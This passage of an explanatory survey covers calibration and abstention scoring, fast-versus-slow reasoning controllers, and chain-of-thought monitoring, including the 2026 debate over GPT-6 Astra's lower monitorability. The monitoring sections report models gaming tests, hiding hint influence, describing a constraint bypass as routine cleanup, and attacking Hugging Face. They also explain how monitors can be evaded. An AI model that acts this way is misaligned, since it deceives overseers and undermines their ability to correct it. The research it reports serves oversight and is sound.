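The model was almost as accurate as the version trained only for right answers, solving 78.0% of the mathematics problems compared with 78.9%. The larger model's calibration error on GPQA fell from 0.090 with the best single-figure method to 0.025, but on SimpleQA it was slightly higher than with one of the simpler methods.

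The first column shows that ordinary training, which rewards a model only for right answers, can make its confidence less reliable. This training raised the smaller model's calibration error on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.609. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on both GPQA and the mathematics problems.

The improvement in mathematics may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. Gains were still substantial on the other three tests, which don't have that problem. Results were weakest on SimpleQA, where the smaller model answered only 5% of questions correctly and its confidence was still far too high after training. Asking twice may matter less than rewarding calibration, since a single confidence figure already gave most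 of the improvement over ordinary training.

An approach that takes less compute is to have a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the first copy's reasoning and then estimate the chance that the answer is right. Mei and colleagues found that this improved calibration in DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so it needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

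Rewards during training are only part of a developer's incentives. Companies also compete on public benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper from September, proposes that benchmarks should give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

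*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 2, only if it is more than 67% likely.

Ravikumar applied this rule to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The table shows three of them, along with an imaginary model that never answers.

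| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranked second of the eight models on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first among them, although it got fewer than 6% of the questions right. The imaginary model beat all eight with either penalty. This is fair in a sense, because each of the eight was wrong more often than right when it answered these questions.

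No experiment in the paper shows that different scoring would make models more reliable, and Ravikumar accepts that developers have already improved abstention through training without it. The proposal is still useful for interpreting results. A wrong answer about a medicine matters more than one in a quiz, so a benchmark that reported scores at several penalties for wrong answers would let people compare models at the penalty that fits their use.

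## Deciding when to answer at once and when to think

Longer reasoning takes time and computing power, and on some questions it adds nothing or makes the answer worse. A system that can either answer at once or reason first needs a way to choose. Most designs choose in roughly the same way, by estimating how hard the input is or how reliable a quick answer would be. They differ mainly in where the estimate comes from.

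### When thinking is worth its cost

A system should think longer when the expected cost of a fast error exceeds the cost of thinking plus the expected cost of a slow error. If *L* is the cost of a wrong answer and *C* the cost of thinking, the condition is:

fast error rate × *L* > *C* + slow error rate × *L*

Suppose fast answers are right 95% of the time and slow answers 99%, and thinking carries a penalty of 2. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, the expected penalty is 5 for answering at once and 2 + 1 = 3 for thinking, so the system should think. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 40, the expected penalties are 2 and 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, so the system should answer at once. The two options are equal when the penalty for a wrong answer is 50. If slow answers are less accurate than fast ones, as on some of the tasks that Gema and colleagues designed, thinking is never worthwhile.

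The average error rate doesn't show most of what a system can gain by choosing when to think. If 90% of questions are easy, with fast answers 99% accurate, and 10% are hard, with fast answers only 59% accurate, overall accuracy is still 95%. With a loss of 40 per error, the average loss per question is 2 for always answering at once and 2.4 for always thinking. Thinking only about the hard questions reduces it to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.6, but the system has to recognise a hard question before solving it.

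### A controller that keeps records

One way to estimate the error rates is to keep a record of past results. Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues at IBM and several universities proposed such a design in 2021 and called it SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI". It has a fast solver, a slow solver and a separate controller, which they call metacognitive because it monitors the system's own thinking. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe how it works:

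1. The fast solver proposes an answer and states its confidence.
2. The controller accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there isn't enough time or memory to do more.
3. Otherwise, it looks up how well each solver has done on this problem and how long it took. It calls the slow solver only if the expected gain is greater than the expected cost.

The quick check in step 2 comes first because the more careful check in step 3 also uses resources. Step 3 applies the cost rule again, using the system's own records instead of the error rates. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assumed the system had plenty of experience with exactly the same problem, which is a weakness because people rarely ask a chatbot exactly the same question hundreds of times.

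*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that repeatedly crossed a simulated grid of 81 squares, with a penalty of 4 for every move and 50 for breaking a rule, such as entering a forbidden square. The fast solver chose the move that had worked best from that square before. The slow solver was a psychological model of how people weigh competing options. The controller assessed more carefully whether to use the slow solver if the system had made 200 or fewer moves from that square, if the current trip was going much worse than usual, or if the fast solver's confidence was 0.4 or lower.

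At first the controller relied mostly on the slow solver. After about 450 of the 1,000 trips, it used the fast solver more often, and trips took less time with no drop in rewards. The fast solver did badly on its own because it could learn only from its own poor moves, but within the system it could learn from the slow solver's moves, much as AlphaZero's network learns from search.

The experiment is a weaker test of the cost rule than it looks. The controller divided the slow solver's expected gain by its cost and required the result to be above zero. Any gain, however small, met that requirement whatever the cost, so cost mattered only when time was running out.

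Later versions changed what the controller does with a doubtful answer. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) reports that the original used a confidence threshold to choose between the solvers, and adds feedback so that the fast solver can try again. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues applied this version to small language models and replaced confidence with an outside test. In one task, the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. A program listed any connected points that shared a colour, and the model tried again. If it kept failing, the controller called a reasoning model.

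On networks of 25 points, this system solved 42% of the problems, compared with 2% for the reasoning model alone. It repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model. These are large gains, but the fast model had up to 15 attempts and a checker that identified its mistakes, while the reasoning model worked alone. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of a reliable checker, which many questions lack, such as whether a contract is fair.

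### Effort settings and routers

Users of language models can often choose whether the model reasons before answering. Some models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, some have levels such as low, medium and high, and others accept a maximum number of tokens. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for testing models on medical cases, explains that commercial providers offer similar controls or a separate reasoning model. A provider can also make the choice automatically. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to either a quick model or a reasoning model.

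*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic methods for deciding when a model should reason, using six open models and tests in mathematics, science and programming. In the simplest, the prompt tells the model to decide how much to reason. In the second, a router, the model first rates the question's difficulty and then answers in the matching mode. In the third, the model starts without reasoning and switches to it if probability is spread over many possible next tokens, a sign of uncertainty. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in thousands in brackets.

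| Model | Always reasons | Never reasons | Prompt | Router | Switches midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8 (26.6) | 18.7 (14.0) | 13.2 (29.2) | 14.0 (24.7) | 14.1 (35.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 (16.4) | 42.4 (5.5) | 47.6 (12.4) | 44.1 (14.3) | 45.8 (21.2) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4 (19.7) | 24.5 (0.8) | 32.9 (4.0) | 29.2 (9.1) | 36.8 (20.4) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 (13.5) | 27.0 (0.9) | 46.3 (8.2) | 39.2 (7.4) | 43.9 (10.0) |
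| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (1.7) | 74.7 (3.3) | 68.9 (2.7) | 75.8 (4.2) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 (8.9) | 72.3 (2.4) | 80.8 (7.4) | 77.8 (7.4) | 74.5 (10.3) |

Ning and colleagues' figures support prompting as the best trade-off for only some of the models, although they conclude that it is consistently the best. For Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, prompting was more accurate than constant reasoning and used fewer tokens. For Seed-OSS-36B, all three methods lost at least five percentage points. The smallest Qwen model did best when it never reasoned.

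Whether saving tokens is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how much an error matters to the user, which a benchmark can't measure. With gpt-oss-20B, prompting saved 15,700 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Reasoning on every question is therefore better if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than about 15,700 / 0.035 ≈ 450,000 tokens.

The label "never reasons" is also misleading. Turning reasoning off removes the separate block of reasoning before the answer, but the model can still write out its steps in the answer itself. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per problem with reasoning off.

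### Training a model to choose

Developers can also train a model to decide when to think. In *When2Think* (2026), half of the training attempts began with a normal reasoning block and half with an empty one, presumably to stop the model from settling on one mode before it had tried the other enough. After training, the model decides whether to reason in the block or close it and answer at once. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) treats reasoning as a tool that the model can call, which makes each choice visible to developers. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) lets an agent choose at every turn between a written chain of thought and a short block of computation that it does not write out.

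Trained models seem to take difficulty into account when deciding whether to reason. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and reasoned more often on the harder AIME. It was more accurate when it skipped reasoning than when it reasoned, but that would happen even if reasoning always helped, because the model skipped it mainly on easy problems.

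Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, trained the parts of the process separately, in four stages:

- In the fast stage, the model answers in at most 1,000 tokens.
- In the checking stage, it has up to 6,000 tokens to decide whether that answer is right.
- In the slow stage, it has another 6,000 tokens to find a different answer if it rejected the first.
- In the summary stage, which takes place only in training, it condenses a successful slow solution into a short one.

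Each stage has its own reward. The checking stage's reward has to be balanced, because a model whose fast answers are usually wrong could otherwise do well by rejecting everything. If *p* is the share of fast answers that are right, the model earns 1 − *p* for accepting a right answer and *p* for rejecting a wrong one. When *p* is 0.25, rejecting everything earns 0.75 × 0.25 on average and accepting everything earns the same, 0.25 × 0.75, so the model can do better only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

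The method raised average accuracy on mathematics and science tests from 25.6% to 27.3% for one model and from 45.9% to 51.0% for another. The first model scored 25.2% with its fast stage alone, nearly as much as the ordinary version, which could write up to 8,000 tokens. In an earlier version of the experiments, leaving out the summary stage lowered fast accuracy by about two points, which suggests that the summaries helped turn slow solutions into better quick ones. But both models were very small, with 1.5 billion weights. The full process also allowed up to 13,000 tokens, so some of the overall gain may have come from the higher token limit.

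Other researchers trained separate versions of a model on quick, intuitive answers and on step-by-step answers to the same questions. The step-by-step version did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and the intuitive version did better on common-sense questions. Choosing between the two based on how uncertain their outputs were worked better than using either one alone on nearly every test. Even a perfect estimate of a question's difficulty would not be enough to make this choice, because a hard question about everyday life may not benefit from written steps.

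### Choosing by the type of action

A web research agent makes many decisions before it answers, and some need more thought than others. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied two of these decisions: writing a search query and choosing which of the resulting pages to visit. They replaced the model that made one kind of decision and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an agent called MiroThinker.

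| Model making the decision | Replaced for searches | Replaced for visits |
|---|---|---|
| Large model with reasoning (the original) | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Large model without reasoning | 57.3 | 64.1 |
| Small model with reasoning | 63.1 | 56.3 |
| Small model without reasoning | 55.3 | 54.4 |

A small model could handle searches if it used reasoning, while visiting pages required a large model but no reasoning. The test had only 103 questions, so a difference of six points is about six questions, but a second agent showed the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues compare searching to System 2 and visiting to System 1. A simpler explanation is that the agent can write almost any query but chooses pages from a short list.

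In one system, a small reasoning model and a large model without reasoning each propose an action at the same time. The system selects one proposal and uses the large model's confidence to decide whether to accept it. In the best case, the agent ran 3.28 times faster with similar accuracy. An advantage of this approach is that the type of action is much easier to identify than the difficulty of a question.

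A robot often can't stop moving while it thinks, so Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots that the company described in a 2025 paper, runs two networks continuously. A vision-language model, which Nvidia calls System 2, interprets the camera images and the instruction about 10 times a second. A faster network, System 1, uses the result to produce motor commands 120 times a second. The robot doesn't have to choose between the two, but its movements may briefly rely on an out-of-date view of the scene.

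### Fast classifiers backed by a slower model

Fast decision models, like those Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested in an online shop, give a probability for each option on a fixed list, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. In a cascade, the software acts on the most likely option if its probability is high enough, and otherwise sends the case to a slower model or a person.

Under the cost rule, the software should pass a case to the slow model when the chance that the fast choice is wrong exceeds *C* / *L* plus the slow model's error rate. With a thinking cost *C* of 2, an error cost *L* of 100 and a slow error rate of 1%, that is 2% + 1% = 3%, so any choice with less than 97% confidence should go to the slow model. If the error cost is 40 instead, the sum is 5% + 1% = 6%, and the confidence threshold falls to 94%. Two companies with the same classifier may therefore need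 different thresholds, and one company may need different thresholds for different kinds of mistake.

Roitman says that specialised models can take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a language model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. If the fast model takes 50 milliseconds, the slow one takes 2 seconds, and the software passes 20% of cases to the slow one, the average time is 0.05 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.45 seconds. As Roitman acknowledges, the speed advantage varies with model size, hardware and input length, so a buyer should treat a maker's figure as a claim about the maker's own set-up.

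Claims about calibration need more caution than claims about speed. A buyer can time a model in an afternoon, but checking its probabilities takes many cases with known answers, preferably from the buyer's own work. Some developers use a method called "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but the name doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is well calibrated. If a model reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, a cascade with a 97% threshold will accept its choices. If each error costs 100, each accepted choice costs 10 on average, whereas using the slow model would have cost 3.

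### When the fast answer is confidently wrong

The slow part of a system can't correct an error on a question it is never run on. In the earlier example, using the slow part only for hard questions gave a cost of 0.6 per question. If the system misclassifies half of the hard questions as easy, the fast part answers them and is wrong 41% of the time, which raises the cost to 1.3. Making the slow part more accurate would barely reduce that cost.

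Psychologists have the same problem explaining what makes a person stop and think. If deciding whether to deliberate itself took deliberation, the person would already be deliberating. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the decision must therefore be intuitive, and that it depends on conflict between intuitions. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is:

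*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

The person deliberates if *U* passes a threshold. Suppose the person can win a prize by drawing a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or a large tray with 9 out of 100. One intuition favours the large tray because it has more red marbles, and another favours the small tray because a higher proportion of its marbles are red. If these intuitions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, uncertainty is 0.9, and the person probably stops to think. If the intuition about proportions has a strength of only 0.2, uncertainty is 0.3, and the person may confidently choose the wrong tray.

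Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, reply that an existing theory already covers this. In the framework of Ackerman and Thompson (2017), a first answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", and people tend to accept the answer without much analysis if that feeling is strong. Newman and Thompson add that De Neys's formula can't explain how people can be sure that an answer is wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Botswana can still be certain that it isn't Edinburgh.

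On either account, a strong wrong intuition can prevent deliberation. The feeling of rightness is also an imperfect guide because it tends to be stronger for answers that come to mind easily, according to *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*.

Systems that switch to slow reasoning when a model's next-token probabilities are spread out work much as De Neys describes, and they have the same weakness. If a model has learned a popular mistake well, it will assign nearly all the probability to one wrong answer, and the system won't switch. Asking the model how confident it is may not help either. Finlay and colleagues found that ordinary training can leave a model's stated confidence no more informative than a coin toss.

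Slow thinking doesn't always make up for a poor fast answer. Chung and colleagues took the fast answers from a version of the model without their training, while the trained version did the checking and slow thinking. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%. When the fast answers came from a version early in training, accuracy was 49.2%, so the slow stage could recover from mediocre answers but not from very poor ones. In the colouring task, too, the reasoning model did better when it saw only the problem than when it also saw the fast model's failed attempts. In program repair, the failed attempts helped, perhaps because a nearly correct program needs only a small change.

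A safer design also uses evidence other than the fast part's confidence. A failed software test can rule out an answer however confident the model is, and the navigation controller took a closer look whenever a trip was going unusually badly. Where no such test exists, an operator can send a random sample of confident answers to the slow model and count the disagreements. This won't catch errors the two models share, but unlike a confidence threshold, it can reveal that the fast model is often wrong when it is confident.

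## Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. The result looks like success, but the agent may have written its plan to do this in its chain of thought. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's conduct by reading that text. A second model usually does the reading, because there is too much text for people to read it all.

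In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of oversight. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their proposal, the monitor flags suspicious cases, and the surrounding software blocks the action, substitutes a safer one or sends the case for closer review.

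### The argument for monitoring

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, require planning, and planning takes many reasoning steps that depend on one another.
2. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited number of such steps in one pass. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
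3. People can understand what the model writes, because it learned to write from human text.
4. So an overseer who reads the chain of thought can notice a harmful plan and stop it.

Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory that overseers can read. Evans and Stanovich use working memory to define deliberate thinking in people.

They also give a reason to expect the text to be candid. In the usual reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer, so the model gains nothing directly by leaving an incriminating thought out of its chain of thought. Models have written "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

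### Needing to write and tending to write

The claim that long reasoning must pass through text is well supported for ordinary transformers, because it follows from how the network works. But it applies only to tasks that a model can't do in one pass. When a model answers directly, an overseer has no reasoning to read, and some harmful acts are simple, such as deleting a database with one command. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that these will become more common as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work.

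They therefore distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. One way to tell them apart is to remove the written reasoning and test whether the model can still solve the problem. When He and colleagues replaced finished chains of thought with filler, the models could no longer solve most of the competition problems they had solved before, so they needed the text for those. They apparently didn't need it for the problems they still solved.

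If a harmful plan would have needed written steps and the chain of thought contains none, the model probably had no such plan. A harmless-looking chain is only weak evidence of this if the model could have planned the act in a single pass. The model might usually write out such a plan anyway, but that habit can change. For example, a developer might penalise long chains to save money, and the model could learn to leave out any step it can do without writing it down.

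Overseers can also watch what a model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, explains that highly destructive actions usually look suspicious on their own. Subtler misconduct is harder to detect from what the model does, because a model that deliberately does poor work may produce the same output as one that can't do better. The chain of thought may show which it is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

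### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. To test this, they often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without acknowledging the hint in its chain of thought, they count the chain as unfaithful.

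In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion weights, using 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on the hint. The table leaves out a sixth manipulation, which only reordered the options.

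| Hint | Answers it changed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| A data label attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79% |

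The overall rate was 70%, ranging from 40% to 90% across models, and model size barely predicted it. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is encouraging because overseers worry more about cheating than about deference to professors.

The 36% in the first row may be too low. A model can switch to the suggested answer by chance, and then it has no influence to acknowledge. Chance switches would make up a larger share of the changed answers when a hint rarely works, and the hint in that row changed only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%).

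These rates also depend heavily on how researchers judge the chains. Young tried another method on the same cases, searching for keywords and sending only the unclear chains to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 54% to 97%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's view determined its answer. Scores for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's main analysis, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that Young's study used more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possibly a later version of the model.

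In a cruder keyword count, signs of the hints appeared in about 88% of the reasoning chains but only 29% of the final answers. Young infers that models suppress the information in their answers, but the models may have answered briefly because nobody asked them to explain their reasons. Either way, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence.

An omission doesn't necessarily make a chain misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a network computes in parallel across many units, so any verbal account of this has to compress and select. A chain that a hint test counts as unfaithful may just be incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the chain as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. Someone who solves the bat-and-ball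 problem on paper writes "2*b* = 0.10" but probably doesn't record that "10 cents" came to mind first.

Reading a model's reasoning works well for catching a long plan, because the model has to write down the steps to use them. It works less well for detecting the influence of a professor's opinion, which can sway the model's choice between two options without any written step. This kind of monitoring should therefore be better at catching a complicated plan than a simple bias.

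### Keeping the text readable

An overseer can't use a chain of thought they don't understand, even if it is complete. Models start with a strong tendency to use words as people do, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains became hard to read during such training. Korbak and colleagues worry that much more of it could make the text drift from ordinary language.

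A developer can reward clear writing, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded its model for staying in one language. But rewarding or penalising what a chain of thought says is risky, because a model penalised for writing "Let's hack" may learn to stop writing the phrase and keep hacking. Training that rewards polite, reassuring answers may also indirectly lead the model to write its chain in the same style, since the same weights produce both.

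Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this pressure. If users could read the chains, OpenAI would have a reason to make them presentable. Korbak and colleagues recognised the same danger but also saw that users might spot problems, so they made no recommendation about showing chains to the public.

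### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but would make less of its reasoning visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A network that runs 60 layers twice can do as many steps in sequence as one with 120 layers, without producing extra tokens.

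The method is attractive because, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. But Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that designs of this kind could let models reason without expressing that reasoning in words, and OpenAI researchers were among the signatories.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and Wildeford pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

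Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. Kahn reports their fear that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary that collects many of the reactions, quotes Ryan Greenblatt making a similar point. He thought Astra's hidden reasoning was probably limited, but saw a natural path from there to models that reason almost entirely without text.

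Pachocki replied within hours, wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. Other OpenAI researchers told critics that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

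The reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but then wrote "great news!" because the increase in depth seemed minor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, thanked Pachocki but still found the direction worrying and asked for an industry-wide standard. Reusing layers adds unwritten computation, as a larger model does, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, noted that it does not in itself suppress written reasoning.

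If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the worst fear, that Astra takes a very large number of unwritten steps in sequence. A model that took 1,000 such steps would have roughly 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, not twice the depth of GPT-4. But the figure doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with that of the model it replaced. Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

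### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's system card reports that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model did, fell substantially from its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra. In each test, one model performed a task and another model, the monitor, answered a question about the first model's conduct. Depending on the test, the monitor had to determine whether a hint had changed the answer, which steps the model had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

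The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

When monitors saw only the chain of thought, they did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed at longer lengths. OpenAI concludes that Astra needs to put its reasoning into words less than Sol does, and is also less likely to do so.

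In a few tests, longer chains didn't help. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification. The hint studies had found the same kind of omission. In a coding test whose constraint made the task impossible, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as routine code cleanup.

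Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of that gain was real, because Astra more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced those answers. But monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's monitoring system does, generally did worse with Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics the models could do without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same chance on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes. That is more than an eightfold increase, which would have taken more than two years at the rate Greenblatt had found in earlier models, one doubling every nine months. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed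 style, with more unclear phrases, although people could generally follow it.

If the result is sound, greater depth alone probably can't explain it. Depth sets a limit on what a network can do in one pass, and earlier models used only a small part of what their depth allowed. A model can therefore get much better at unwritten reasoning just by learning to use the layers it has.

### Disagreement about the cause

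Pachocki, in an essay three days after the release, gave three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on chain-of-thought monitoring:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to train many of those interactions directly, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at controlling what they write in their chains. The UK institute found that Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.
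- Better training on text has made models more capable without any written reasoning.

OpenAI is confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning and went together with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress isn't enough to explain the fall in monitorability, which is too large to fit the earlier trend. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. Outsiders can't settle the matter. The cleanest test would compare the same model trained with and without recurrent depth, but nobody has published such a comparison.

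The commentary also points out that OpenAI's explanation is the more alarming one. Companies could agree not to use recurrent depth if it caused the fall, but avoiding one design won't help if models become harder to monitor simply because they become more capable.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it behaved better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chains of thought, which have become less informative. Astra may have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less, or because its chains of thought revealed less of its misconduct. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a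 limit" without other ways of checking its models, but its system card does not specify the limit.

### A rule for what counts as readable

To compare Astra with GPT-4, or to hold a company to a limit, people need to agree on what they are measuring. The length of a model's unwritten reasoning depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Redwood Research has proposed a rule for deciding this, in work that first appeared on its blog in September 2026. A step counts as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", if it meets three conditions:

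- The model first learned to produce its output at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that first training. It can't pass on raw vectors, newly invented symbols or blends of several words.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.

Without the last condition, a developer could satisfy the others by having a model that reasons in vectors spell out each vector as a string of English words. An overseer would recognize the words but learn nothing from them. Redwood Research adds that a developer must not adjust the weights by tracing errors back through the readable step, because that could turn the step into a private code.

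Redwood Research calls the longest run of computation between readable steps the model's NLS depth. This measure is a version of opaque serial depth with a stricter standard for what counts as human-readable. The table applies it to several designs.

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| A model that writes an ordinary chain of thought | Depth of one pass |
| Several agents that exchange written messages and keep written notes | Depth of one pass |
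| A model with recurrent depth | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| A model that stores unwritten memories and reads them later | Grows with the longest chain of such memories |
| A model whose written chain has become garbled in training | Depth of one pass |
| A model trained to do several written steps in a single pass | Depth of one pass |

Among open models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers, but Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are unusually deep for their layer counts. Redwood Research considers Kimi-K3's design somewhat concerning but attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure to a flaw in the measure, which counts long sequences of very small calculations that contribute little to the model's computation. Redwood would be surprised if any company's unpublished design had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model, though this is only a guess.

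The main advantage of NLS depth is that a company can calculate it from a design before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. Monitorability tests require a trained model, and their results depend on the choice of tasks and monitors.

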